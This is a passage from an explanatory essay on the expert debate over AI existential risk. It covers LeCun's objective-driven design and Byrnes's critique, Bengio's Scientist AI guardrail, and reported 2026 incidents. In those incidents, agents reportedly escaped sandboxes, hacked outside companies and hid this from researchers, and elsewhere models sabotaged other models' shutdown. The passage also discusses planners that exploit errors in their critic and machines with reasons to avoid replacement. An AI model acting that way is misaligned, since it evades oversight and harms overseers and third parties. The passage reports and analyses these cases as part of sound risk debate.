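| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
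| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, by 0.28 points, or 7% of the scale's range. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than existential ones. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (*P* = 0.051). If real, it would count as distraction from present harms, but it did not recur in the larger Study 3.

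*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, took the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her wording fits the evidence better, because participants rated each danger separately and could rate them all highly, while foundations have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time. The participants also read only a few headlines in one sitting, which is a poor approximation of years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open its effects on funding, expertise, regulators' attention and the political agenda.

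The evidence about institutions is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the claim that talk of extinction had diverted politicians. They note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They also cite Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI* (2023), which found that searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organizations in the field were still receiving money. But interest in AI in general rose after ChatGPT came out, so present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

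Alexander and his colleagues estimate that papers on bias, fairness and similar concerns outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Microsoft alone reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, while all companies combined had perhaps 125 alignment researchers, according to a rough projection from 2022. A large field can still lose people to a small one, but these numbers make it hard to believe that concern about extinction had taken over AI research by 2024.

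Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a communications firm, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. If this is right, campaigners against extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too. A few warnings to ministers could still change a government's priorities without moving the public, and none of these studies measured how officials divide their time.

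## Whether designers can be relied on to build obedient machines

LeCun's main answer to the risk proponents has changed little since the 2019 thread, where he said that only an incompetent designer would give a superintelligent machine a dangerous objective. In Seoul in October 2026, as Park reports, he said that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

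1. What a machine tries to do depends on the objectives its designers give it.
2. Designers can find objectives that keep a superhuman machine obedient.
3. The people who build such machines will be competent and careful enough to use those objectives.
4. If someone builds a dangerous machine anyway, better machines will stop it.

LeCun supports the second premise with a specific design, which is easier to examine than a general appeal to good engineering.

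### LeCun's design

LeCun described the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In slides from the following year, LeCun (2023) lists its modules and calls the approach "objective-driven AI". Suppose someone asks a household robot to clear a table. It would work roughly like this:

1. A configurator sets up the other modules for the task.
2. A perception module turns the camera images into a summary of the situation, such as a knife on the table and a child beside it.
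3. An actor proposes a sequence of actions.
4. A world model predicts the situation that each action would lead to.
5. A cost module gives each predicted situation a number for how bad it is.
6. The actor changes the sequence to bring the total cost down, and the robot carries out the best plan it finds.

LeCun thinks the world model is the part today's AI most lacks. He explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that it should predict a summary of what the robot will see rather than every pixel, because most of that detail is unpredictable. Similarly, one can use the gas law to predict the pressure in a tank without tracking any molecules. With such a model, a machine can search for actions that lead to a chosen result. A pure language model produces one word after another without doing this search.

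The cost module has two parts. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the intrinsic cost as hard-wired and unable to learn. It measures immediate "discomfort", such as damage to the robot or a violation of a hard-coded rule. The critic does learn, and it predicts how much intrinsic cost lies further ahead. In simplified form, the robot looks for the actions that minimize

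IC(*s*₁) + IC(*s*₂) + … + IC(*s*ₙ) + V(*s*ₙ)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the situations the world model predicts, IC is the intrinsic cost of each, and V is the critic's estimate of the intrinsic cost of everything after *s*ₙ.

The guardrails are terms in the intrinsic cost. If clearing the table quickly saves 10 points and leaving a knife within a child's reach costs 1,000, the robot rejects every plan that it predicts will leave the knife there. This is how LeCun hopes to guarantee obedience. A plan that breaks a rule gets a bad score before the robot moves, whereas the developers of a language model can only train it to give bad answers less often. (He has softened on language models too. In 2023 he called them intrinsically unsafe, but in Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers.)

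The guarantee holds only if the rules cover the harm in question and the robot correctly predicts when a plan will cause it.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that LeCun barely addresses the hardest part, which is what the intrinsic cost should contain. LeCun's 2022 paper has only a few phrases about this, mentioning equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity, and social drives such as enjoying human company and praise and being pleased when people nearby are happy.

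Pain, hunger and curiosity give a machine reasons to escape human control. If it is penalized whenever its battery runs low, it has a reason to secure a power supply that nobody can cut off. The coffee robot has the same incentive, but here the designers have built it in. Byrnes argues that leaving out these drives would not solve the problem, because a machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentive.

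The social drives are supposed to push the other way, but Byrnes doubts they would work. He has to guess how engineers would build them, and supposes that people would watch video from the robot and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would then train a neural network to predict these scores, freeze it and put it inside the intrinsic cost. The robot could get a nearly perfect score by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind would be pretty likely, and sees no strong reason to think otherwise.

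The underlying problem is that both parts of the cost module must evaluate situations unlike any in their training. The frozen network has to score scenes that nobody labeled, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans that the robot has never tried. Occasional mistakes matter more than they would if the robot encountered them at random, because it searches for low-cost plans and so tends to find terrible ones that the critic wrongly scores as excellent.

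Searching more plans makes the robot more capable, but it also uncovers more of the critic's mistakes. As a rough illustration, suppose the critic makes a mistake of this kind about one plan in a million. A robot that considers 1,000 plans has a 0.1% chance of finding such a mistake. The chance rises to 63% at a million plans and to more than 99.99% at 10 million.

One possible remedy is to penalize plans that look unfamiliar. Byrnes thinks the idea may have some merit, but says the obvious versions would also stop the machine from learning new things or doing research, which is much of what people want a superhuman machine for.

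In the comments, one reader objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's summary of a scene, not raw video, which might make it harder to fool with strange images. Byrnes answered that people would then have to label internal states they cannot read, and that the meaning of those states would shift as the world model learned while the intrinsic cost stayed fixed. Another commenter suggested training separate networks to translate the states into ordinary language, and slowing the world model's learning so that people could keep up, perhaps so much that it would hardly change within five years. The translation would help if it were accurate, but it would be hard to persuade a company to accept such slow learning when its competitors release a new model every few months. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer reply to Byrnes, also tries to save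 the design by changing it.

LeCun's 2022 paper says that the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning and to outside changes, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Yet in 2019 he had said that people must be able to change a machine's objectives whenever bad effects appear. Designers could meet both requirements by building a new version to correct mistakes, but a machine that minimizes its present cost would then have a reason to avoid being replaced.

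LeCun does not appear to have replied to Byrnes, though he has said more generally that alignment will be manageable and that discussing it is speculative until someone has a design for human-level AI. He could also point out that a position paper leaves every part of a design vague. Byrnes anticipates this defense and compares the paper to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that puts off asking whether the species will care about people. He thinks all other work on such a plan should stop until someone has answered that question. He accepts that machines modeled on the brain can probably be kind, since people sometimes are, but warns that kindness may depend on growing up with a human body among other humans.

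Byrnes's objection shows that the second premise is a research goal and not yet a result. It doesn't show that LeCun's design would fail, partly because Byrnes had to fill in so much of the design himself. LeCun would presumably accept that the premise is still a goal, since he said in Toronto that the work would be long and hard. He expects engineers to solve the problem as they go, starting with weak machines in sandboxes. The calculation above suggests that this may not be enough. A cost module that works well in a machine that considers a thousand plans may fail in one that considers ten million, so a good record with weak machines is limited evidence about strong ones.

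### Using good AI to stop bad AI

In 2019 LeCun claimed that a specialized machine could always neutralize a rogue one. He has since argued more broadly that good people will also have powerful AI and will use it to stop bad people who have it. Byrnes replies that this assumes somebody knows how to build powerful AI that is on our side. In his article on LeCun's design, Byrnes worries that researchers will discover, and perhaps publish, how to build capable machines that ignore human welfare before anyone knows how to build friendly ones.

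The reply works much better against accidents than against misuse. If a terrorist has an obedient AI, then obedient AI can be built, and the police can have it too. They might still lose, because they have to protect every power station while the terrorist needs to break into only one. If a company has lost control of its own AI, other companies may have the same problem, because they have probably used similar methods. Suppose ten companies each have an AI with a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misaligned is one in ten billion. If the cause is a flaw in a training method they all share, the chance is one in ten.

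Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Companies train their models differently, and the shutdown tests found large differences between models. But the companies all pretrain on much the same human writing, and in some experiments models sabotaged the shutdown of other models. Models that do this would be less reliable at policing other AI systems.

An AI that polices other AIs does not need to be a general-purpose agent, though. A monitor that reads another system's actions and raises an alarm needs very little freedom to act. LeCun's 2019 point about specialized machines is most plausible for such monitors, and Bengio has proposed something similar.

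### Whether AI should have goals

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that he calls non-agentic, meaning that it would try to understand the world without trying to achieve anything in it. His non-profit, LawZero, is building one. According to Fortune (2025), it will give the probability that an answer is correct instead of a definite answer, and Bengio says it will have a "sense of humility".

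Bengio wants to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that probability was too high. He also hopes that work on such a system will lead to agents that are themselves safe.

LeCun wants machines to have both goals and built-in limits, while Bengio wants the most knowledgeable part of a machine to have no goals. The two reportedly argued about this on Facebook in 2026, after Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, but their published work is a more reliable source for their views.

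The designs are more alike than the disagreement suggests. Without its actor and cost module, LeCun's machine would be a world model that only makes predictions, which is close to a Scientist AI. Both men want to separate knowledge of the world from the choice of actions, and to have something check an action's consequences before the machine takes it.

LeCun also told Manyika that future AI should be able to predict how reliable its own predictions are, which is close to what Bengio wants from his probabilities. LeCun says that a learner unsure what an action will do should try it and see, as infants do when they throw their toys off a highchair, but for a guardrail like Bengio's, uncertainty about harm is a reason not to act. LeCun was explaining curiosity, not recommending dangerous experiments. Still, a powerful machine that learned by trying things out would depend heavily on its guardrails.

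In the same conversation he compared future AI systems to research assistants who are better than their supervisors at solving problems, and said "we will still be their boss". The comparison describes the relationship he hopes for but not what would maintain it. A machine would not have a human assistant's salary, career or conscience to keep it obedient, only what its designers managed to put in the cost module.

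In Bengio's proposal, an agent that keeps proposing actions until the guardrail allows one may find an action whose danger the guardrail underestimates, just as LeCun's planner may find the critic's mistakes. The guardrail has no goals that would lead it to help the agent, so it is safer than using a second agent as the monitor, but it still has to be right about unfamiliar actions. Someone could also ask a good predictor which actions would achieve a goal and then carry them out. Bengio calls for regulation as well, so he evidently does not expect the design to be enough.

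### Rival readings of the 2026 incidents

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked other companies. The incidents tested the premise that the people who build advanced AI will be competent and careful.

LeCun blames poorly secured sandboxes. He told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Good evidence supports this explanation, at least for OpenAI. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had switched off certain safeguards so that the tests would reveal the models' full abilities, and that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company also missed several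 warning signs in the weeks before.

Bengio thinks better security would not remove the cause. In September 2026, his *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced the behavior to the way companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate text by people pursuing their own goals. Then it learns by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, completed tasks and behavior that human raters like. Nobody rewards it for wanting to escape, but training makes it good at finding whatever actions lead to success, and sometimes escaping is one of them. Larger models with more training are better at finding such actions, so Bengio expects the misbehavior to become more severe unless companies change how they train.

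Hinton reads the events in much the same way. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports him saying that people had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that the agents also learned to cooperate and hid what they had done from the researchers. Their main concern, Hinton said, is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He allows that a really smart AI told to reduce carbon dioxide would understand that it wasn't meant to get rid of people, but he worries that it would take control anyway, because that is often the easiest way to get things done.

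Hinton and LeCun therefore agree that the agents were doing a task people had given them. They disagree about the agents' attack on an outside company and their concealment of it, which nobody had asked for. OpenAI calls these actions an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the tests. Its report draws lessons for both security and alignment, including that persistence makes a model useful but can amplify misalignment. The two explanations are compatible, because serious damage requires both an agent that tries to get out and a sandbox that fails to contain it.

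Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as a person. Bengio has some sympathy with this objection, and writes that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight, and that he does not mean to excuse the companies. By Chalmers's test, much of the argument over whether the agents went rogue is about words. Without the word "rogue", the two sides can still disagree about whether similar agents would try to escape a well-built sandbox.

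That question can be tested if researchers count escape attempts as well as escapes. Stronger containment reduces the number of escapes but doesn't change an agent's tendency to look for a way out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes difficult tasks "without a safe exit" in its explanation of what happened. If agents stop trying to escape once they have clear rules and an accepted way to give up, LeCun can fairly say that ordinary engineering solved the problem. If they keep trying despite both, Bengio's explanation becomes much more likely. Ma reports that OpenAI later disclosed more hacks, some of them after it had added safeguards. This suggests that the problem was harder to fix than "totally preventable" implies, but it doesn't show whether the security or the training was at fault.

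The outside investigation could not settle the matter either. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that three researchers had six days to examine an enormous amount of material. The researchers relied on one of the models involved to do much of the reading, and OpenAI did not give them access to the unreleased model behind most of the activity.

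LeCun's explanation creates a problem for his argument. If he is right, some of the best-funded AI developers in the world built bad sandboxes, and at least one of them overlooked the warnings. He concludes that nobody needs to worry, because competent people would have prevented the incidents. But the third premise is that the people who build advanced AI will be competent and careful, and by his account these developers were not careful enough. His best reply is that they are also building the wrong kind of machine. The incidents cannot show whether that is true, because nobody has yet built an AI of comparable ability on his design.

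## Authority, motives and changes of mind among the Turing Award winners

Most readers cannot check LeCun's or Bengio's design, so they may instead ask whom to believe. That choice is hard because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for the same line of work. Since 2023 they have also argued in public about each other's judgment and about who gains from the fear of AI.

### What a split among experts can tell an outsider

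In November 2023 Hinton used the disagreement among experts as an argument. LeCun called the risk of an AI takeover tiny, and Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again* quotes Hinton's complaint that LeCun was giving great weight to his own opinion and almost none to those of many "equally qualified experts". LeCun answered that he just thought those experts' assumptions were wrong.

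Hinton's point is a good argument against extreme confidence. When two people with the same training look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions, either may be mistaken. This weakens Hinton's position less than LeCun's, because Hinton can allow a good chance that LeCun is right and still put the risk at 10%, whereas LeCun can't allow much chance that Hinton is right and still call the risk tiny. LeCun's answer is fair, since an expert who can name a faulty assumption need not defer to the people who make it. But an outsider then has to judge whether the assumption is faulty, which was the original difficulty.

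An outsider can safely conclude that people who understand neural networks as well as anyone alive can disagree about whether to fear them. But the split doesn't mean that the chance of disaster is about 50%, or that Hinton and Bengio are right because they outnumber LeCun. Three colleagues who have known each other for decades are not a representative sample. They also won the award for making neural networks learn, while the risk depends partly on how companies, armies and governments behave. Bengio accepts in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that judging the risk takes expertise in several fields besides AI. LeCun made a similar point in April 2026, when he said that even AI leaders are not qualified to predict how AI will affect employment, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026). By that standard, LeCun is also speaking outside his expertise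 when he says he is confident that companies will not release dangerous machines.

Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't help much, because the result depends on the kind of average. Digital Watch Observatory's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarizes an interview in which Hinton put the chance of catastrophe at about 20% within 20 years and called such numbers gut feelings. LeCun's comparison with asteroids implies something like 1 in a million per century. Leaving aside the different periods, the ordinary average of the two figures is 10%, which suits someone who thinks one of the two men is right but has no idea which. Forecasters sometimes prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the product, when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Here it is about 0.045%, less than 1/200 of the ordinary average.

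Both sides have also appealed to the rest of the field. In an October 2023 post, reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, LeCun wrote that very few academics believed in the "doomsday scenarios" and called Hinton, Bengio and Russell "singular-but-vocal exceptions". Bengio cites a survey from that December in which the median AI researcher put a 5% chance on extinction-level harm. Both descriptions can be accurate. Few researchers expect a catastrophe, but at least half of those who answered gave it a chance of 5% or more, which would be an unacceptable risk in aviation.

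### Hinton and Ng on what researchers should agree about

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, replied in a newsletter, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (Ng, 2023). He could not see how AI could cause extinction, but because he respected the signatories, he promised to talk to people who could and to report what he learned.

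He then recorded a conversation with Hinton. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* reports two conclusions. First, AI researchers need something like the consensus among climate scientists, at least on the main threats, because otherwise politicians and companies will pick whichever expert suits them. Second, researchers should urgently settle whether chatbots understand what they say. Hinton thinks they do. A language model turns words into large sets of features and predicts the next word from how these features interact, which he regards as understanding and as much like what brains do.

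The comparison with climate science holds only in part. Climate scientists came to agree because they had a long temperature record and a well-tested explanation of warming. If AI researchers agreed mainly to impress governments, their agreement would no longer be evidence of whether the danger was real. Hinton's suggestion makes more sense as a list of questions to work on.

The question of whether chatbots understand probably shouldn't be at the top of that list, because settling it wouldn't require Bengio or LeCun to change his mind about extinction. In his 2024 essay, Bengio calls the similar question of whether AI has "true" intelligence a distraction, because a system's abilities are what matter. LeCun expects future machines to understand the world and thinks they will be safe.

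The conversation was friendly but did not lead to agreement. By the autumn Ng was telling US senators, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped". In November Marcus, in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, named two main issues in a new quarrel on the social network X: how to regulate AI, and whether deep learning understands anything. Hinton and Ng shared a stage again in August 2026, at a conference in Las Vegas, where Hinton called the recent sandbox escapes "scary", according to Buntz (2026) in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*. The Current reported that AI's pioneers still had no consensus on its biggest challenges.

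### The charge of regulatory capture

On October 29, 2023, as DailyAI records, LeCun accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, of attempting regulatory capture. Regulatory capture means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. LeCun said that Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open research, and that if the campaign succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". Hassabis denied the charge in a CNBC interview, as NBC Chicago reported.

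Ng made a harsher accusation that week, telling an Australian newspaper that large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, "a datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory", according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). This evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because Hinton did not give up a career to warn people. TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* quotes him explaining that he left at 75 and had always planned to retire at that age. Still, it is hard to see why a retired professor would campaign for rules that protect his former employer.

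LeCun wrote that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to put AI research under lock and key. He was criticizing the consequences of their warnings, not accusing them of bad faith. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that "lying" was "a big word that I haven't used" and that some technology leaders were genuinely worried, though he thought they exaggerated and had a superiority complex. The possible consequences are a reason to be careful about which rules to adopt, but they don't show that the warnings are false.

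Bengio answered both parts in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). On extinction, he said of LeCun that "he doesn't know — nobody knows", and that ruling it out without strong evidence was dangerous. He largely agreed about capture, calling the concentration of power "the number two problem" and saying governments should listen to independent voices, not only to technology companies.

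LeCun and Bengio both fear a world in which a few companies control AI, but they disagree about whether to publish powerful models to prevent this. In a Facebook exchange earlier that October, after LeCun had called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists to speak up, Bengio compared publishing such systems to handing out dangerous weapons, VentureBeat reported. LeCun replied that AI is meant to enhance human intelligence, while weapons are meant to do harm. This misses Bengio's point, since people can use a tool for things its makers never intended. When Hinton joked, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer", he assumed that AI models are as dangerous as nuclear weapons, which LeCun denies.

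### What a motive can and cannot show

MIRI, a research institute that has long worked on AI risk, wrote in a 2017 reply to a skeptic that argument "screens off" authority. Once people have heard and understood someone's reasons, they learn little more from the person's standing. The same holds for motives. If a used-car dealer points out that the tires are new, any buyer can check, and the dealer's commission doesn't matter. But a buyer who is told only that the car has never given trouble has to rely on the dealer's honesty, so the commission matters a good deal. Few people can fully check an argument about machines that don't exist yet, so they still have to trust the speaker to some extent.

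How much a motive should reduce that trust depends on whether the person would have said the same thing anyway. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% belief in the danger. A company head would warn about it with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not, because warnings are good for business. Hearing the warning should raise the reader's belief to

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 6.6%.

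If a retired scientist would warn with probability 0.8 when the danger is real but only 0.1 when it is not, the same calculation raises the reader's belief in the danger from 5% to about 30%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a limit on arguments from motive. If the scientist would have warned whether or not the danger was real, the reader's belief stays at 5% and does not fall below it, so even a proven motive is no evidence that AI is safe.

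The companies have a commercial motive to support regulation. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. But it also described the people lobbying hardest for regulation as those with the most to lose from a slowdown. Strict rules could cost the companies more than they gain from having fewer rivals, so their motive depends on which rules they ask for.

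LeCun also has interests. In 2023 he worked for Meta, which gave its models away and would have been hurt by limits on open release. That October he praised it as the one big company "not lying about AI existential risk". He now chairs AMI Labs, which builds an alternative to language models and needs investors to believe his claim that language models are a dead end. But there is evidence that he is sincere. He said much the same before AMI Labs existed, and leaving Meta did not change his view of extinction risk. He also does not seem to care only about weakening his opponents. In June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, he condemned the move and compared it to banning the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*).

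O'Brien (2023) noted in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that Bengio was the only one of the three who never took a job with a technology giant. But he runs a non-profit that would struggle to raise money if donors thought AI was safe. He also argues from motive himself, observing in his 2024 essay that people who oppose regulation often have a financial or personal interest in going faster. LeCun thinks fear of extinction helps big companies, and Bengio thinks dismissing that fear does. Both can be right, since some companies want rules and others don't, and in that case neither motive is much evidence about AI.

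### Bengio's written reply

Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, from July 2024, is the fullest written reply from any of the laureates. By then he had debated LeCun, whom he calls a friend, many times. He answers 13 reasons for not worrying, including that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the worry is a form of Pascal's wager, that nobody can measure the risk, and that it is too late to regulate. The table lists the other nine.

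| Objection | Bengio's answer |
|---|---|
| AI only predicts the next word and has no true intelligence | The danger depends on what AI can do, however it does it |
| Human-level AI is decades away | Nobody can be sure, and laws and treaties take years or decades |
| AI will match people but not surpass them | AI that matches the best AI researchers is enough, because a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies |
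| Superhuman AI will be kind | Nobody has shown this, and bargains hold only when neither side is confident of defeating the other |
| Companies will build only safe AI | Profit and safety can conflict, as they did with fossil fuels and the drug thalidomide |
| A slowdown would delay great benefits | A later cure for cancer is better than a serious risk of losing everything |
| China will win if the West slows down | Uncontrolled AI would harm both, and both can afford safety research |
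| Treaties will not work | Few companies make advanced chips, so governments could build checks into the hardware |
| Everyone should have access to the best models | Nobody can repair a published model once its flaws come to light |

Bengio's answer about companies bears most directly on LeCun. Developers give an AI a goal, G, and a description of what it must not do, S. Because S is in ordinary language, it only approximates what they mean. If the AI can easily achieve G while respecting every reading of S, nothing goes wrong. If it can't, it has to look for a reading of S that permits what it needs, as a team of lawyers looks for a loophole in tax law. Legislators can close loopholes one at a time, but he doubts that people would get many attempts against something smarter than the best legal team.

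In office-task experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models broke more rules when the approved procedure was unavailable, which supports the mechanism. But most models still usually followed the rules, so a conflict between G and S makes models more likely to use loopholes but doesn't ensure that they will.

Bengio also disputes LeCun's claim that good people's AIs will defeat bad people's, because some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. His main example is biological weapons. Human attackers hesitate to use a germ that might kill them too, whereas an AI would not face that risk. This is a serious point, but it assumes that the AI could manage without the people who run its power stations and make its chips. Bengio acknowledges elsewhere in the essay that such an AI would need robots to do the physical work.

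One point in the essay has held up well. Bengio wrote that a single advance might combine GPT-4's knowledge with the planning ability of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and the first reasoning models came out within months. The essay is weakest as a reply to LeCun, because Bengio says optimists cannot offer a method for controlling even current AI without examining the design LeCun had proposed for that purpose two years earlier.

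### LeCun and Amodei in 2026

By 2026 LeCun was mostly criticizing company heads. Capacity reported that in May he advised people not to listen to them because they have a "vested interest" in making their products look powerful. In October, when he called Amodei "deluded", he also said that people in AI safety usually have an agenda. Constantin reports that LeCun meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and devotes much of its effort to AI risk. LeCun called it "super toxic" and accused its followers of paranoia. Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

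On November 22 LeCun responded on X to a video of Amodei testifying to Congress. He accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 to get open models banned and keep control for himself. He called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Anthropic says it never sought a ban on open models.

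The video was more than three years old. According to a Chinese report by Han Haiyang (2026) for the news site Phoenix, Amodei had argued in the hearing, on July 25, 2023, that a company that runs its own model can watch how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do. The company can do none of this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then copy and alter the model. In his post, LeCun replies with a claim about Amodei's motives, but Amodei could want control and still be right that nobody can recall a published model.

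LeCun had offered a better argument in June, which at least addressed the danger. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports his view that language models spread knowledge, as printing did, and that society will deal with their misuse as it dealt with spam and scams after email arrived. Nobody could recall email either, and people coped, but they had years to do so and no single scam could do irreparable harm. LeCun and Amodei disagree about whether the same will be true of AI.

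LeCun's mention of GPT-2 is also evidence, but only partly in his favor. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was vice president of research, held back the full version of this language model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Researchers at Cornell University later had people rate the credibility of its output out of 10. The full version scored 6.91, and an already public model half its size scored 6.72. Holding back the larger model had evidently achieved little by then, and a false alarm is a fair reason to discount the next alarm from the same person. But Amodei did not found Anthropic until 2021. If he has made the same argument since GPT-2, he was making it before he had that company to protect, which is evidence of sincerity, as LeCun's consistency is for the same reason.

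LeCun's two accusations also fit together poorly, because a deluded man believes his own warnings and one who hypes dangers to keep control may not. In an earlier post that The Decoder reported, LeCun treated these as alternatives, saying Amodei was either dishonest or had a "huge superiority complex". The difference affects how far to trust Amodei. If he is sincere, his warnings are at least evidence of what someone with close knowledge of the strongest models believes about them.

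### Who changed their mind, and on what evidence

Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds in the months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and neither attributes the change to a debate. Hinton said in spring 2023 that he had recently revised his view of how well such systems could reason. Later that year he gave two reasons, recorded in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. The first was that language models such as ChatGPT and Google's PaLM had improved very fast. The second was that digital intelligence has an advantage of scale, because thousands of copies of one network can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words.

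Bengio said at the Munk Debate that he had long thought superhuman AI was far off, and changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. He writes that, like most AI researchers, he had expected such abilities to take decades more. By then he had been reading the occasional safety paper for about ten years, and in the 2019 thread he had doubted that people could be sure of handling a machine with the wrong values. In a later talk, he said that he had known some of the arguments about danger but "didn't take it seriously" until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. By May 2023 he felt "lost" over his life's work, according to *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023).

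Bengio describes an emotion that made him pay attention to arguments he already knew. A skeptic might object that emotion is not evidence, and it does not bear on whether those arguments are sound. Wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the change of mind, because few people want to believe that their life's work may be a disaster. But two friends who reacted to the same event within months of each other provide little more evidence than one would.

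The speed of progress impressed both Hinton and Bengio. It is good evidence about when very capable AI might arrive, but not much evidence about whether such AI would obey. LeCun can therefore accept that ChatGPT surprised people and still see no reason to change his conclusion, which is based on how engineers will build later machines.

He has not changed this view. In June 2023 he called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, and in October 2026 he told Forlini that he had "zero concerns". Some of his supporting views have changed. He has softened on the safety of language models, and he no longer suggests that human-level AI might be as little as five years away, saying in May 2026 that it is not coming any time soon. Both changes make the future look safer, and he made them while AI was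 improving faster than most forecasters had expected.

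## How fast AI can change the world: "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a reassurance that, unlike LeCun's, doesn't depend on how engineers will build future machines. They argue that even if AI capabilities advance quickly, the effects will take decades to arrive, because a better model changes little until people have built products with it, learned to use them and reorganized their work. If they are right, people will have time to notice and correct mistakes.

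### Four stages and their speed limits

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to social change into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. The table's examples and measures come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, and the limits come mostly from the essay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
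|---|---|---|---|
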